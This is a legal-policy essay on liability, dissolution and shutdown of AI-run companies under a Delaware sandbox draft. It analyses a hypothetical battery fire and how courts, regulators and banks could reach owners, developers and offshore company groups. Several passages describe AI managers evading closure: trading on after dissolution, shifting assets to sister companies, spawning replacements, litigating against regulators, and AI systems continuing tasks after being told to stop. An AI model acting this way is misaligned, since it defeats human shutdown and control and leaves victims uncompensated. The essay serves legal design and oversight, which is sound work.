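| The AIC had adequate capital and broke no law | No, unless the top-up duty covers the family's claim |
| Its capital was too low when it shipped the battery | Yes, if the top-up duty covers the family's claim; otherwise only if a court pierces the veil under ordinary law |
| The owner used the AIC to sell batteries without tests that a statute required | Yes |
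| The AI manager skipped those tests and the owner did not notice | Unclear |
| The fire came from a car battery, a product outside the stated purpose that appeared in every monthly report | Yes |
| The owner told the manager to save money on tests that no statute required | Probably, for the owner's own negligence |

The unclear case depends on the draft's unusual definition of a wilful violation. In most of the law, a wilful violation is deliberate or at least reckless. The draft also counts a violation as wilful if "the person committing the violation" should have known that the law prohibited the conduct, but it does not specify whether that person is the owner or the AIC. If it is the AIC, almost every violation will be wilful, because another section presumes that an AIC knows anything its AI agent could work out. Whether an owner who left the software alone has to pay would then depend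 on whether the owner had "used" the company to break the law.

The General Assembly could fix this by asking whether the owner knew or should have known about the violation, the test it already applies to business outside the stated purpose. That would give an owner a reason to read the reports. If the rule required actual knowledge, an owner could avoid liability by not reading them. The draft should also state how much an owner owes under the exceptions. It provides only that the owner "is liable", which could mean for the harm the violation caused or for all of the AIC's debts.

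### Lipton's doubt and the owner's own conduct

Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, a law professor, questioned on the Business Law Prof Blog whether an AIC would give owners the protection its designers intend. The draft's text supports her doubt. The top-up duty might let the family collect the $800,000 without piercing the liability shield. On one reading, carelessness alone can trigger both exceptions for unlawful or unauthorised business. The owner of an ordinary Delaware limited liability company faces neither the top-up duty nor these exceptions. Yet Zeberkiewicz described the shield to Spotlight Delaware as the incentive to join the sandbox.

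Under section 81-302(c) of the draft, an AIC's owners can also be held liable under other law for their own conduct. A plaintiff who sues an owner for negligence does not have to pierce the veil, which would make the owner pay the company's debt and requires proof that the owner abused the company form. The owner can be liable for their own carelessness even if the company is well funded and well run. The US Supreme Court made the same distinction in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). It held that a parent company is directly liable for pollution at a subsidiary's plant if the parent itself operated the plant, and it sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether this parent had.

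An owner of the battery company might be negligent in choosing software that had failed safety evaluations, rewarding it only for sales, or ignoring the many scorched batteries that customers returned. An owner who does nothing is harder to sue, because the law does not generally oblige a shareholder to supervise the company for the benefit of strangers. The sandbox makes such an owner easier to sue, because an applicant must describe the risks to people who are not its customers and swear that it can shut the AI agent down. The public could not see the application, but the family could demand it from the owner once a lawsuit began. If the application mentioned fires and the owner never checked for them, the family would have good evidence of neglect.

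Section 81-301(d) could also expose owners to liability. If an AIC loses its AI manager, the owner must run the business until a replacement is in place, and has 30 days to find one. An owner who ships untested batteries during that period cannot blame the software.

Some lawyers would instead treat an AI agent like an employee and make its employer pay for the harm it does at work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable on this basis only if the employee has committed a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence), and software that owes no legal duties cannot commit one. In any case, Delaware's draft would make the AI agent an agent of the AIC, not of the owner.

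Better evidence cannot make a negligence claim succeed against an owner who took reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the possibility that such care will not eliminate the risk of harm from AI agents, and asks whether negligence is then an adequate framework. An owner who bought good software, tested it and read every report would owe nothing, leaving the family still $800,000 short.

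Suing the owner can even reduce the money the company has left. The draft lets an AIC advance the owner's legal fees if the owner promises to repay any they weren't entitled to. If the AIC advances $80,000 for the owner's lawyers, $120,000 remains for the family unless the owner repays the fees.

A legislature could avoid most of these arguments by making owners liable for all accident losses the company cannot pay. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a version of this for ordinary corporations in 1991, with each shareholder paying in proportion to their shares. Critics replied that collecting from thousands of small shareholders would be hard and that the rule would disrupt share trading. Neither objection applies to an AIC, which has one owner and no traded shares. A more serious problem is that the rule would deter founders with savings and attract founders with none. In the sandbox,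 liability would also reach only the company that owns the AIC, unless the rule extended to the people behind that company.

A better rule would limit the owner's liability to accident victims only while the AIC holds the required mix of insurance, bonds and reserved cash. An owner who let this cover lapse would owe any damages the company couldn't pay. The family would need to prove only that the cover was missing, which is much easier than proving that the owner dominated the company or should have known about the tests.

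### When there is nobody behind the veil

None of this helps against an ownerless company. Delaware's draft dissolves an AIC that has no owner, but if a court pierced the veil of the kind of company Bayern describes, it would find nobody behind it. Where two companies own each other, piercing the veil of either one leads only to the other. If each holds $200,000, the family can collect $400,000 at most. The founder might be liable for negligence in setting the company up, but the family would have to find the founder and connect the fire to choices made years earlier.

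Making sister companies liable for each other's debts is more promising. In *Mortimer v. McCool* (2021), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court accepted that a court could sometimes make one company pay the debts of another under common ownership, but it refused to do so in that case. Gouchev observes in *Piercing The Corporate Veil After Mortimer v. McCool* (2026) that courts now look more closely at holding-company structures.

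How much this helps depends on how much money the group has. If the same software controls 300 ownerless companies with $20,000 each, the group has $6 million and can pay the full $1 million.

A rule based on common ownership would miss those 300 companies because they have no owners to compare. A statute would have to group them by which person or AI system can spend their money. Using the same commercial AI model should not be enough to group companies together. A bakery and the battery company might both rent the same model from the same developer, with different instructions and separate bank accounts, and that would not connect the bakery to the fire. But if one running system can move cash between two companies, the statute should treat them as a single business, whatever the register shows. The rule would be failing if groups formally broke up while money continued to flow between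 their members.

Creditors can already recover some of that money under the law on voidable transfers. If a company transfers assets for less than they are worth and is left unable to pay its debts, its creditors may be able to get the lost value back. This suits AI-run companies well because creditors only have to show the price and the state of the company's finances, without proving that any person or software meant to cheat them. If the battery company paid a sister company $60,000 for cells worth $45,000 and was left with too little to pay its debts, the family could pursue the sister company for the $15,000.

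### Making the developer pay

The developer of the AI manager may be the only solvent party left, particularly when a company has no owner. To win a negligence claim, the family would have to show that the developer could have foreseen this kind of harm and failed to take reasonable care. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that AI systems can act in ways that nobody explicitly programmed and that neither the developer nor the business using them could entirely foresee. American courts also disagree about whether software is a "product" and therefore subject to stricter rules on defective products. Developers usually cap their liability in their contracts with customers, but the cap does not bind the family because it never signed such a contract.

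California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the airline claimed that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

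The California statute only removes a defense and does not create a new claim. A plaintiff must still prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it. The statute also does not change limited liability. If the house had been in Sacramento, the battery company could not have blamed its software, but it would still have had only $200,000.

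#### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, goes further. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to private property and lost data. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

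Suppose the battery had burned down a house in Lyon. Under the directive, the battery company would be liable without proof of fault, but it would be as short of money as in Ohio. Because the company is based outside the EU, the firm that imported the battery would also be liable for the whole loss. The victim could therefore recover the missing $800,000 from the importer, without the battery company's owner having to pay.

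Whether the AI developer would owe anything is less certain. A developer is liable for software that controls how the battery charges, because that software is a component of the battery. The AI manager that chose the supplier is not a component, so the family would have to argue that it was itself a defective product and that its defect, not just the faulty cells, caused the fire. The directive deals mainly with software that is built into products or that people use directly, and the courts have yet to decide how far it covers software that runs the manufacturer.

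#### How much of the loss a developer should bear

Zucca, whose abstract appears on Legal Theory Blog, concludes that under current liability rules a developer bears "only a small fraction" of the harm its model's defects cause. He compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors, which gives it less reason to care whether borrowers repay. Regulators make the lender keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca likens the developer to the lender and accident victims to the investors, except that the victims never agreed to the risk and could not set a price for it.

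Zucca finds that 5% would be far too little. The developer should bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work. In the example of the 100 battery companies that share one model, a faulty update has a 1% chance of occurring each year and would cause 100 fires and $100 million of damage, of which the companies can pay $20 million. Suppose extra testing by the developer would halve that chance.

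| What the developer bears | Yearly saving to the developer from the tests |
|---|---|
| 5% of the unpaid loss ($4 million) | $20,000 |
| All of the unpaid loss ($80 million) | $400,000 |
| The full harm ($100 million) | $500,000 |

Tests that cost $450,000 a year and prevent $500,000 of expected harm are worth running. A developer that is liable only for losses the companies leave unpaid would save just $400,000, so it would not run the tests for that saving alone. The companies would save the other $100,000, and if they could see the tests, they would pay enough extra for the safer model to cover the developer's $50,000 shortfall. If they can't see the tests, only full liability gives the developer enough reason to run them.

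One drawback of this approach is secrecy. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society relies on them to do. The danger is greatest under a negligence rule, because an internal memo about a risk may be the best evidence against the developer. Liability for defects regardless of fault weakens the incentive to avoid finding or disclosing risks, because the developer pays whether or not it knew about the defect, but the same memo may still help a plaintiff prove that the defect existed. Regulators should be suspicious if developers' published safety reports get shorter after such a law takes effect.

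Developer liability also fails when the model is free to download. The developer may be in another country, and it cannot see who runs the model, update their copies or charge them for the risk. If an ownerless company runs such a model, the family could have no one to sue except the company itself, so a state that permits ownerless companies would need to secure money for compensation before they start trading.

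When there is both an owner and a developer, a legislature can divide the loss by cause. The owner should be responsible for the instructions and for leaving the company without cover, and the developer for defects in the model. A court could often tell these causes apart by giving the same model the battery company's information with neutral instructions and seeing whether it still approved the cells. If it did, the fault is probably in the model, particularly if it did the same at other companies with different owners. If it rejected the cells until the court added the owner's sales target, the owner should pay.

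## Dissolving the company and stopping its software

Damages from an owner or developer may pay to rebuild the family's house, but they do not stop the battery company from selling more of the same batteries. A state can try to stop those sales by dissolving the company.

### How a company ends

Most companies dissolve because their owners decide to close them. A public official can also dissolve a company, usually for a failure that is easy to prove, such as unpaid tax or a missing registered agent. This is called administrative dissolution, and a company can often reverse it by paying what it owes. Disputed cases go to court. For example, an attorney general may ask a judge to dissolve a company that has broken the law, or owners may ask because they can no longer agree on how to run it.

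A dissolved company continues to exist while it is wound up. During that time, somebody collects its assets, pays its debts and gives the owners whatever remains. Secured lenders take the value of their collateral first. Certain taxes and wages usually come next, followed by ordinary creditors, including suppliers and accident victims. If too little is left to pay the ordinary creditors in full, they share it in proportion to what the company owes each of them.

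The Delaware General Assembly draft broadly follows this order, but an owner who has lent money to an AIC counts as one of its creditors. Suppose the battery company owes its owner $50,000 and the family $1 million. If the two debts rank equally, the family would get about $190,500 of the company's $200,000 and the owner would get about $9,500. A court can sometimes rank an owner's loan below the other debts, but the family would have to ask for this.

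### The entity, its assets and its activity

Dissolving a human-run firm normally ends three things quickly: the legal entity, the managers' control of its assets, and the activity itself. The court's order directly ends only the entity. The managers hand over passwords because hiding them would be contempt of court, and employees stop coming to work when nobody pays them. Anyone who keeps signing contracts for a company that no longer exists may have to perform them personally. Blycha and colleagues observe that legal responsibility for a company's conduct ultimately leads back to identifiable humans. An order against a company has practical effects because of those humans.

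An AI manager faces none of these personal risks. Suppose a court dissolves the battery company and a receiver takes over its bank account. If the software also controls $20,000 in cryptocurrency and its rented computing costs $100 a day, it could run for another 200 days, taking orders on a website and passing them to a supplier that ships directly to customers.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the milder example of an automated newsletter whose owner nobody can identify any more. The software keeps sending issues and making payments because neither requires an owner. Researchers have also seen AI systems continue a task after being told to stop, so a regulator should not rely on an AI manager's cooperation.

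| What has to end | What ends it | Sign that it has not ended |
|---|---|---|
| The legal entity | An order or filing in the state that formed it | The register still lists the company as active |
| Control of the assets | Someone else takes over the bank accounts, passwords and keys | Money moves without the receiver's approval |
| The activity | Someone shuts down every copy of the software, or its suppliers stop serving it | Customers still receive batteries |

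### Delaware's rules for ending an AIC

Under section 81-601 of the draft, an AIC dissolves when its operating agreement provides for it, when its owner decides, when it has no owner, or when the Court of Chancery orders it. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask for a court order. They must show cause, and the draft gives four examples:

- The AIC has had no AI agent for at least 30 days.
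- It is not adequately capitalized.
- It is acting outside its stated purpose.
- Its activities are unlawful.

The court may order a remedy other than dissolution, so it could make the owner replace the AI manager instead of closing a sound business. People who live beside a warehouse full of overheating batteries are not yet creditors, so they would have to persuade an official to apply to the court.

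The rule on losing an owner could dissolve a company without anyone noticing. An owner who goes bankrupt automatically loses ownership, and the AIC then dissolves even if it is profitable. The last owner's legal representative "may" wind it up, but the draft does not require anyone to, and no owner is left to update the register. The software could keep trading for months. The draft should require the representative to notify the registry and either wind up the company or ask the court for a receiver.

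#### The administrator's order

Section 8009 provides a much faster procedure. The Secretary of State, who administers the sandbox, could immediately suspend or revoke an owner's participation and order the AIC dissolved. The Secretary would need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the owner has done, is doing or is about to do any of a list of acts that includes crimes, deceptive trade practices and anything "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents".

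The owner could appeal a suspension or revocation to the sandbox committee, but the Secretary chairs it and appoints two of its ten voting members. A tied vote would presumably leave the order in place. The draft rules out any further appeal from the committee's decision, including judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act. An owner might still argue in court that the procedure violates the constitutional right to due process.

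Speed matters because software can do a lot of damage while a lawsuit is pending. But a single official could close a lawful business without proving anything to a judge. A better rule would let the Secretary suspend the business at once but require court approval within, say, 14 days to dissolve it. Suspension meets the need for speed, and the Secretary can reverse it if the suspicion was wrong.

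The grounds also refer to the owner's conduct, not that of the AIC or its AI manager, so an owner could argue that the software acted alone. The committee can make rules that add grounds for suspension and revocation, and it should add misconduct by the AIC.

#### The promise to stop the software

The draft relies mainly on applicants' sworn statements to ensure that the software itself can be stopped. Section 8005 requires an applicant to swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent when the test ends, or sooner if officials suspend or revoke its participation. The applicant must also describe its emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity.

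No provision expressly orders the owner to use this ability, sets a time limit or requires a demonstration. An owner might close one account with the model's provider and consider the agent terminated while a copy still runs on another server. A human who knowingly swears a false statement risks prosecution, which makes the promise somewhat more credible. But a statement that is true when sworn can become false if the software later changes.

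The committee can attach conditions to its approval, so it could require a shutdown drill before trading begins and after each major software change. The owner would stop the agent at a time chosen by an inspector, who would then check that the company sent no payments or messages for a day. A failed drill would reveal the problem while the company was still small.

The draft also needs a rule on who runs an AIC during winding up. It lets a dissolved AIC keep trading for a reasonable time to get a better price for its assets. Another section requires an owner whose AIC lacks a manager to appoint a new AI agent within 30 days. Read literally, these rules could require an owner who had just terminated the software to install a replacement in order to close the company. Companies that are winding up should be exempt from the 30-day requirement.

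Unpaid tax leads to cancellation much more slowly. The Secretary of State would cancel an AIC's certificate only after three years without payment, and the Act, which expires 36 months after enactment, would probably lapse before this happened to any AIC. The Attorney General could also ask the court, on five days' notice, to bar an AIC in arrears from doing business.

### What a late claimant can recover

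Suppose the battery company dissolves with $200,000, pays $50,000 in debts and distributes the remaining $150,000 to its owner. It publishes a notice of dissolution in a Delaware newspaper on 1 April 2028. A fire then causes $1 million of damage. Under sections 81-603 and 81-604, how much the family can recover from the owner for the company's debt depends on the dates.

| What happens | Most the owner owes for the company's debt |
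|---|---|
| The fire comes before dissolution, the company writes to the family, and the family misses the deadline in the letter | Nothing |
| The fire comes in 2030 and the family sues by 1 April 2031 | $150,000 |
| The fire comes in 2030 and the family sues in May 2031 | Nothing |
| The fire comes in June 2031 | Nothing |

A company's letter to a known claimant must allow at least 120 days from receipt to submit a claim. If the company rejects a claim that arrived in time, the claimant has 90 days to sue. For other claims, a single newspaper notice starts a three-year limit on suing, and an Ohio family is unlikely to see that notice.

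Even a family that sues in time is $850,000 short. If two houses burned down, the families would have to share the $150,000, because the cap applies to all claims together. The families could still sue the shop that sold the battery, or sue the owner for the owner's own negligence.

In the last row of the table, the family loses its claim before the fire happens, because the three-year limit on claims runs from the notice. Suppose the company sold a batch of batteries just before publishing the notice, and the batteries last eight years and are equally likely to catch fire in any of those years. Five-eighths of the fires would then happen too late for a claim.

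The cap may also encourage an owner to dissolve early. While the company is trading, the family can argue after a fire that the owner must add a little over $900,000 to its capital. Once the company has dissolved, the owner will argue that the cap limits the debt to $150,000. So an owner who sees customers returning scorched batteries has a reason to close the company before a house burns down. The draft should state that the cap does not reduce liability for the owner's own misconduct or for capital the owner should already have put in.

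Payments before dissolution don't count towards the cap. If the minimum capital is $100,000 and the accounts include nothing for a possible fire, the owner could take almost $50,000 the week before dissolving. That would cut the family's maximum recovery to about $100,000, unless a court reversed the earlier payment.

*Human Indignity* (2018) describes how a company run by an algorithm could avoid responsibility for a task, legal or illegal, by creating a legally independent company that carries it out and then ceases to exist. Delaware's sandbox would slow this down because every innovation needs its own application, but a founder who used ordinary limited liability companies would not face that obstacle.

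Section 81-605 offers victims some protection by letting a dissolved AIC ask the Court of Chancery to decide how much security it must provide for future claims. The court can appoint someone to represent unknown victims at the company's expense. It considers facts known to the AIC, and the draft presumes that an AIC knows whatever its AI agent could work out, so a pattern in customer complaints should count. But the application is optional, and an owner can instead publish the notice and wait three years.

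A stronger rule would forbid the final payment to the owner until the company had bought run-off insurance, which covers claims that arrive after a business closes. If the risk from batteries already sold stayed at 2% a year, three years of full cover would cost about $60,000 before the insurer's overheads and leave the owner $90,000. Eight years would cost $160,000, more than the company has left.

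For almost any AIC, the three-year claim period would run past the Act's expiry, so it is also uncertain whether claims would survive. Courts often preserve liabilities that arose under an expired statute, but the draft should provide for this expressly.

### A group of companies that resists closure

So far the battery company has been a single company in the state that regulates it. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that machine-run companies would be a step towards disempowering humans. *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) explains that companies have gained many rights over several centuries, and that an AI running a company can use all of them. These include the right to fight closure in court.

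In Hoel and Aguirre's hypothetical Marshall Islands scenario, when regulators pursue one of the thousands of M-corps, the group files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and, as Markovic reports, creates new companies to hold those assets. Existing law is relevant to each of these steps.

#### Registering abroad

American courts generally recognise a company validly formed under foreign law. An Ohio court therefore cannot dissolve a Marshall Islands company, but it can forbid the company to trade in Ohio and appoint a receiver for property within the court's reach. States also require foreign companies that do business there to register and appoint a registered agent, and often refuse to hear lawsuits from companies that haven't.

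Other countries can be stricter. In 2008, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company with its head office in Germany as a partnership, a form in which partners are personally liable for the debts. This approach would be hard to apply to an M-corp with no head office and no humans to count as partners.

Closing a company across borders is slow even when humans run it. Darbyshire (2026), in *$64 million question mark hangs over bid to shut down finance firm*, reports on the Wilton Group, an Isle of Man business whose pension subsidiary collapsed and left 17,000 British pensioners facing uncertainty. In July, a petition to wind up the group was on hold until a court ruled on the jurisdiction behind a $64 million American judgment. A regulator dealing with thousands of M-corps could face the same delay repeatedly.

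#### Filing court challenges

Mass litigation would be harder for M-corps than the scenario suggests. A company generally must appear in an American court through a licensed lawyer. A thousand challenges would therefore need lawyers willing to sign them, and courts can punish lawyers who file baseless papers. Judges can also combine cases that raise the same question, and a challenge does not usually suspend an order unless a judge agrees.

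Gathering evidence may cause more delay. Markovic notes that a company's criminal guilt depends on what its employees intended, while the evidence of an M-corp's intentions would be in reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that are hard for humans to read. Civil claims that depend on the price and date of a transfer avoid much of this problem.

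#### Moving the assets

The law on voidable transfers, also called fraudulent transfers, fits this step well. Creditors can undo transfers made for too little money, and also transfers the company made to put its assets out of their reach. Courts infer that intent from circumstances, such as a payment to a related company soon after a lawsuit begins. Later recipients may also have to repay the money unless they took it in good faith and gave value for it. A sister company with the same AI manager would struggle to show good faith. In most American states, creditors usually have four years from the transfer to sue.

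The family may still spend more on winning than it recovers. Suppose the battery company's $200,000 passes through five sister companies in five countries within a minute. If the family needs a $50,000 lawsuit in each country, it will spend $250,000 to recover $200,000.

An injunction could stop the money before it leaves. A federal injunction binds the company, its officers and agents, and anyone who knows about the order and actively helps to break it, so a sister company or bank that did so could be in contempt. But the US Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999) that federal judges cannot freeze a defendant's assets before judgment merely to protect an ordinary claim for damages. The family would have to rely on state law or on a claim to particular assets, such as money from a voidable transfer. Regulators often have wider powers under their own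 statutes, and English courts can freeze a defendant's assets worldwide.

#### Creating replacements

Courts can hold a new company liable for an old one's debts, or bind it to an injunction against the old one, if it is the same business under another name. To decide this, they often check whether the two companies have the same owners and officers. A group of companies with no owners or officers would escape that test unless courts also considered which software controls the money.

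Someone also has to register the replacement companies. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned a law firm in Panama and five people who worked there over services the firm had allegedly provided to Iranian shippers, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Shipping Law Firm for Alleged Shadow Fleet Services* (2026). The firm had registered the company that owned a ship that then allegedly moved Iranian goods. Software can fill in a registration form, but a firm that registers companies for a living can lose clients and bank accounts if it is sanctioned.

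The group shrinks only if regulators close companies faster than it can replace them. If it registers ten new companies a day but can open only two bank accounts a week, regulators who close three companies with bank accounts each week will eventually leave it with none that have accounts. Regulators have a legal remedy for each step of the scenario, but each remedy applies to one company at a time, and they cannot end the campaign by arresting an organiser.

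### Whether dissolution is already an off-switch

Alexander and Simon (2026) take the opposite view of companies in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. The paper is mainly about a future AI with the rights of a natural person, and it responds to critics such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who fears that giving AI systems rights would prevent humans from switching them off. Alexander and Simon argue that companies don't raise this problem, because the state created them and can dissolve them. They call this power "an off-switch for the corporation, one which is already in place".

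A company's legal status gives it no permanent right to exist. The Delaware draft reserves the legislature's power to amend or repeal the whole chapter for existing AICs. But permission to dissolve a company does not give anyone control of its money or software. The power to dissolve a company also belongs to the state that formed it, so regulators in Ohio cannot dissolve an M-corp from the Marshall Islands.

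Alexander and Simon's distinction between an off-switch and a kill-switch is more useful here. An off-switch suspends an AI system and stores its current state and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), while a kill-switch destroys the system. For an AI-run company, suspension should usually come first. Deleting the software could destroy evidence of why it approved the batteries and the only key to $20,000 in cryptocurrency that a receiver could use to pay the family.

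### Cutting off money, computing and the model

Officials who cannot dissolve a company can still act against the businesses it depends on.

| Lever | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Ordinary payments and receipts | The software uses cryptocurrency or a sister company's account |
| Cloud computing contract | Software on that provider's machines | A copy runs elsewhere |
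| Licence | Lawful sales in a regulated trade | The business needs no licence, or buyers do not check for one |
| Order to the model's provider | The company's access to that model | The company has downloaded the model or switches to another |

Banks are the best place to start, because they need licences and already have staff and systems for freezing accounts. Hoel and Aguirre suggest updating the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, so that banks refuse to serve M-corps. This would reach foreign companies even if the country that registered them didn't cooperate. But it could push some companies to use cryptocurrency, so regulators should watch for a drop in bank payments without a matching drop in sales.

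Freezing the battery company's bank account would leave its software with 200 days of computing, but the cloud provider could suspend the software the same day. The order to suspend it should also tell the provider to keep a copy of the software for the receiver. An order to the model's provider should name the company's account, not the model, because naming the model could also shut down a bakery that uses it.

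A court's power over a provider that has done nothing wrong is less certain. The Ooki DAO judgment covered firms that hosted the DAO's website, but nobody appeared in court to contest it. A plaintiff should therefore send the provider a copy of any injunction against the company. A provider that then knowingly helps the company break the order risks contempt itself.

Licences work more slowly but can last longer. If shops may sell only certified batteries, withdrawing the certificate affects every seller of that product, including a replacement company with a new name and bank account.

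Fagan suggests a way to assign ownership of software that nobody appears to own. If the software runs on a machine that one person or firm uses exclusively, ownership would follow the machine. If it runs in the cloud, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody would become its owner. Governments or charities could pay bounties for harmful software that nobody wants.

Bounties could recruit people who are better than regulators at finding software. But Fagan wants untraceable AI to return to productive, taxable use, so a finder might restart the battery business. If the company is under a dissolution order, the finder should have to hand the software to the receiver in return for a fixed share of the recovered money. With a 10% share, the finder of the $20,000 in cryptocurrency would receive $2,000 and the company's creditors would receive $18,000.

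Officials should normally secure the money and suspend the software before they announce a dissolution, because an announcement gives the manager time to move both. They should cancel the registration last, because until then the family can sue the company and a receiver can recover property in its name.

Delaware's certificate of cancellation would need to state only the AIC's name, its formation date and the fact that it is cancelled. The certificate should also state who now controls the company's accounts and keys, and confirm that its software has stopped. The draft already makes anyone who signs a filing affirm its accuracy under penalty of perjury, so a human could face prosecution for knowingly certifying a shutdown that had not happened.

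## Requiring a human who answers for the company

The threat of a perjury charge works only if a human signs the certificate. Fines, fiduciary duties and shutdown orders work better when somebody close to the company has money, a career or liberty to lose. If an AI-run company has no such person, the law can require it to appoint one.

Hoel and Aguirre, as Markovic reports, propose requiring every company that a state charters, or that does business there, to have a person whom the authorities can identify, who really controls the company and who answers for its conduct. This would restore the risk of prison, which an M-corp does not face. The proposal fits Rhee's principle for all business firms that no person or machine should operate a firm unless the law can impose duties on that operator and hold it accountable for them.

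Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. Suppose the battery company's owner pays someone $5,000 a year to take the title. If the chance of a fire is 2% a year, a court would hold this person liable after half of all fires, and liability would take everything they own, then the expected cost of the job is 1% of their wealth each year. Someone with $20,000 in savings would expect to lose $200 and gain $4,800 overall. The fee is too low only for people with more than $500,000, so if the job is left to the market, it will go to those with the least to lose.

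### Human directors and hired names

Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, so one company cannot be another's sole director, according to the Act's official notes. If a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one and set a deadline of one to three months. Ignoring the order is an offence. An AI manager that makes 10,000 decisions a day would make about 300,000 to 900,000 before the deadline.

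The Act requires a company to have at least one human director but places few conditions on that person. A director must be at least 16 and not disqualified, but needs no particular skill and can sit on any number of boards. The other directors can be companies, including overseas ones, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Corporate directors a stop start reform*. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, yet by August 2026 it was in force only for limited purposes. Until it takes full effect, an M-corp from the Marshall Islands could sit on a British board with one human who agrees to everything.

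For decades, people have sold their services as nominee directors, lending their names to boards and acting as somebody else instructs. Investors also appoint nominees who do real work, so the label alone doesn't show that a director is only lending a name. In 2012 the *Guardian* and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found 28 nominees whose names appeared on more than 21,500 companies, an average of 768 each, which would allow 37.5 seconds per company in an eight-hour day.

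Courts have sometimes punished nominees. In 1999 an English judge disqualified a resident of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, who was a director of more than 1,300 companies. In the Weavering case in the Cayman Islands, two relatives of a hedge fund's manager sat on the fund's board and signed what he sent them. After the fund collapsed, a judge ordered them in 2011 to pay $111 million. An appeal court reversed the order in 2015 because the fund's constitution excused its directors from liability for everything except wilful neglect or default, and the court found that they had only been careless. British law makes such clauses void. Any rule requiring an accountable human needs the same provision, or companies will be able to excuse that person in their own constitutions.

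Since November 2025, Britain has required directors and controlling owners to verify their identity, which at least confirms that directors exist. A year later, about 90% of live companies had complied and officials had verified more than 12 million appointments, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. The Insolvency Service's first three convictions brought fines of £80, £166 and £307, according to its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). The £307 fine went to a director who had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague carry on.

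This is good progress against invented directors, but it does not stop a real person with a valid passport from serving as a director without ever looking at the company's accounts.

### Rules that follow responsibility

Britain's senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread across the financial industry, assigns responsibility based on a person's job instead of their title. Regulators approve each senior manager in advance, and a written statement sets out which parts of the business that person answers for. To penalise a manager, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post. The government first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the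 regime began.

A case involving the British bank TSB comes close to the problem of an AI manager. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Abarca, who had not written the software, had accepted a contractor's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. A regulator could similarly judge the overseer of an AI agent by whether they had made adequate checks.

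American law has a harsher rule for a narrower set of offences. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of certain crimes, mostly under food, drug and environmental statutes, without taking part in them or knowing about them. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. His fine was $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two executives of an egg producer whose eggs had spread salmonella.

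The doctrine applies only to people who had the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and a defendant can argue that he was powerless to do so. A clerk whom the battery company pays to hold a title would have a good defence, while an owner who could rewrite the software's instructions would not. That is the right result, but an owner could also try to become powerless by choosing software that nobody can interrupt. The law would therefore have to make giving up control an offence in itself.

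It is hard to say how much harm either rule prevents. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the senior managers regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. Penalties against individuals have been rare, which could mean that managers are careful or that cases are hard to prove.

### Finding the person in control

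Disclosure of beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control a company, is meant to identify the person behind a hired figurehead. Britain requires companies to report them. The definition in Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) includes anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, anyone who can appoint or remove directors, and anyone who otherwise influences key decisions, even without formal ownership. That last category could cover a person who writes an AI manager's instructions. However, a British company can report that it has no such person, and an ownerless company presumably would.

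The United States has mostly given up on requiring companies to disclose their owners. From 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there. The result is backwards for the M-corps that worry Hoel and Aguirre. A Marshall Islands company that registers in Ohio might have to report who owns it, but forming a Delaware company instead would avoid the requirement.

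### Delaware's representative

The Delaware General Assembly draft has a weaker requirement for an accountable human. An AIC's owner may itself be a company, so the human is the owner's representative, who receives copies of lawsuits against the AIC and can be sued in Delaware. The draft gives the representative no duties, requires no skill, and adds no liability beyond what other law imposes.

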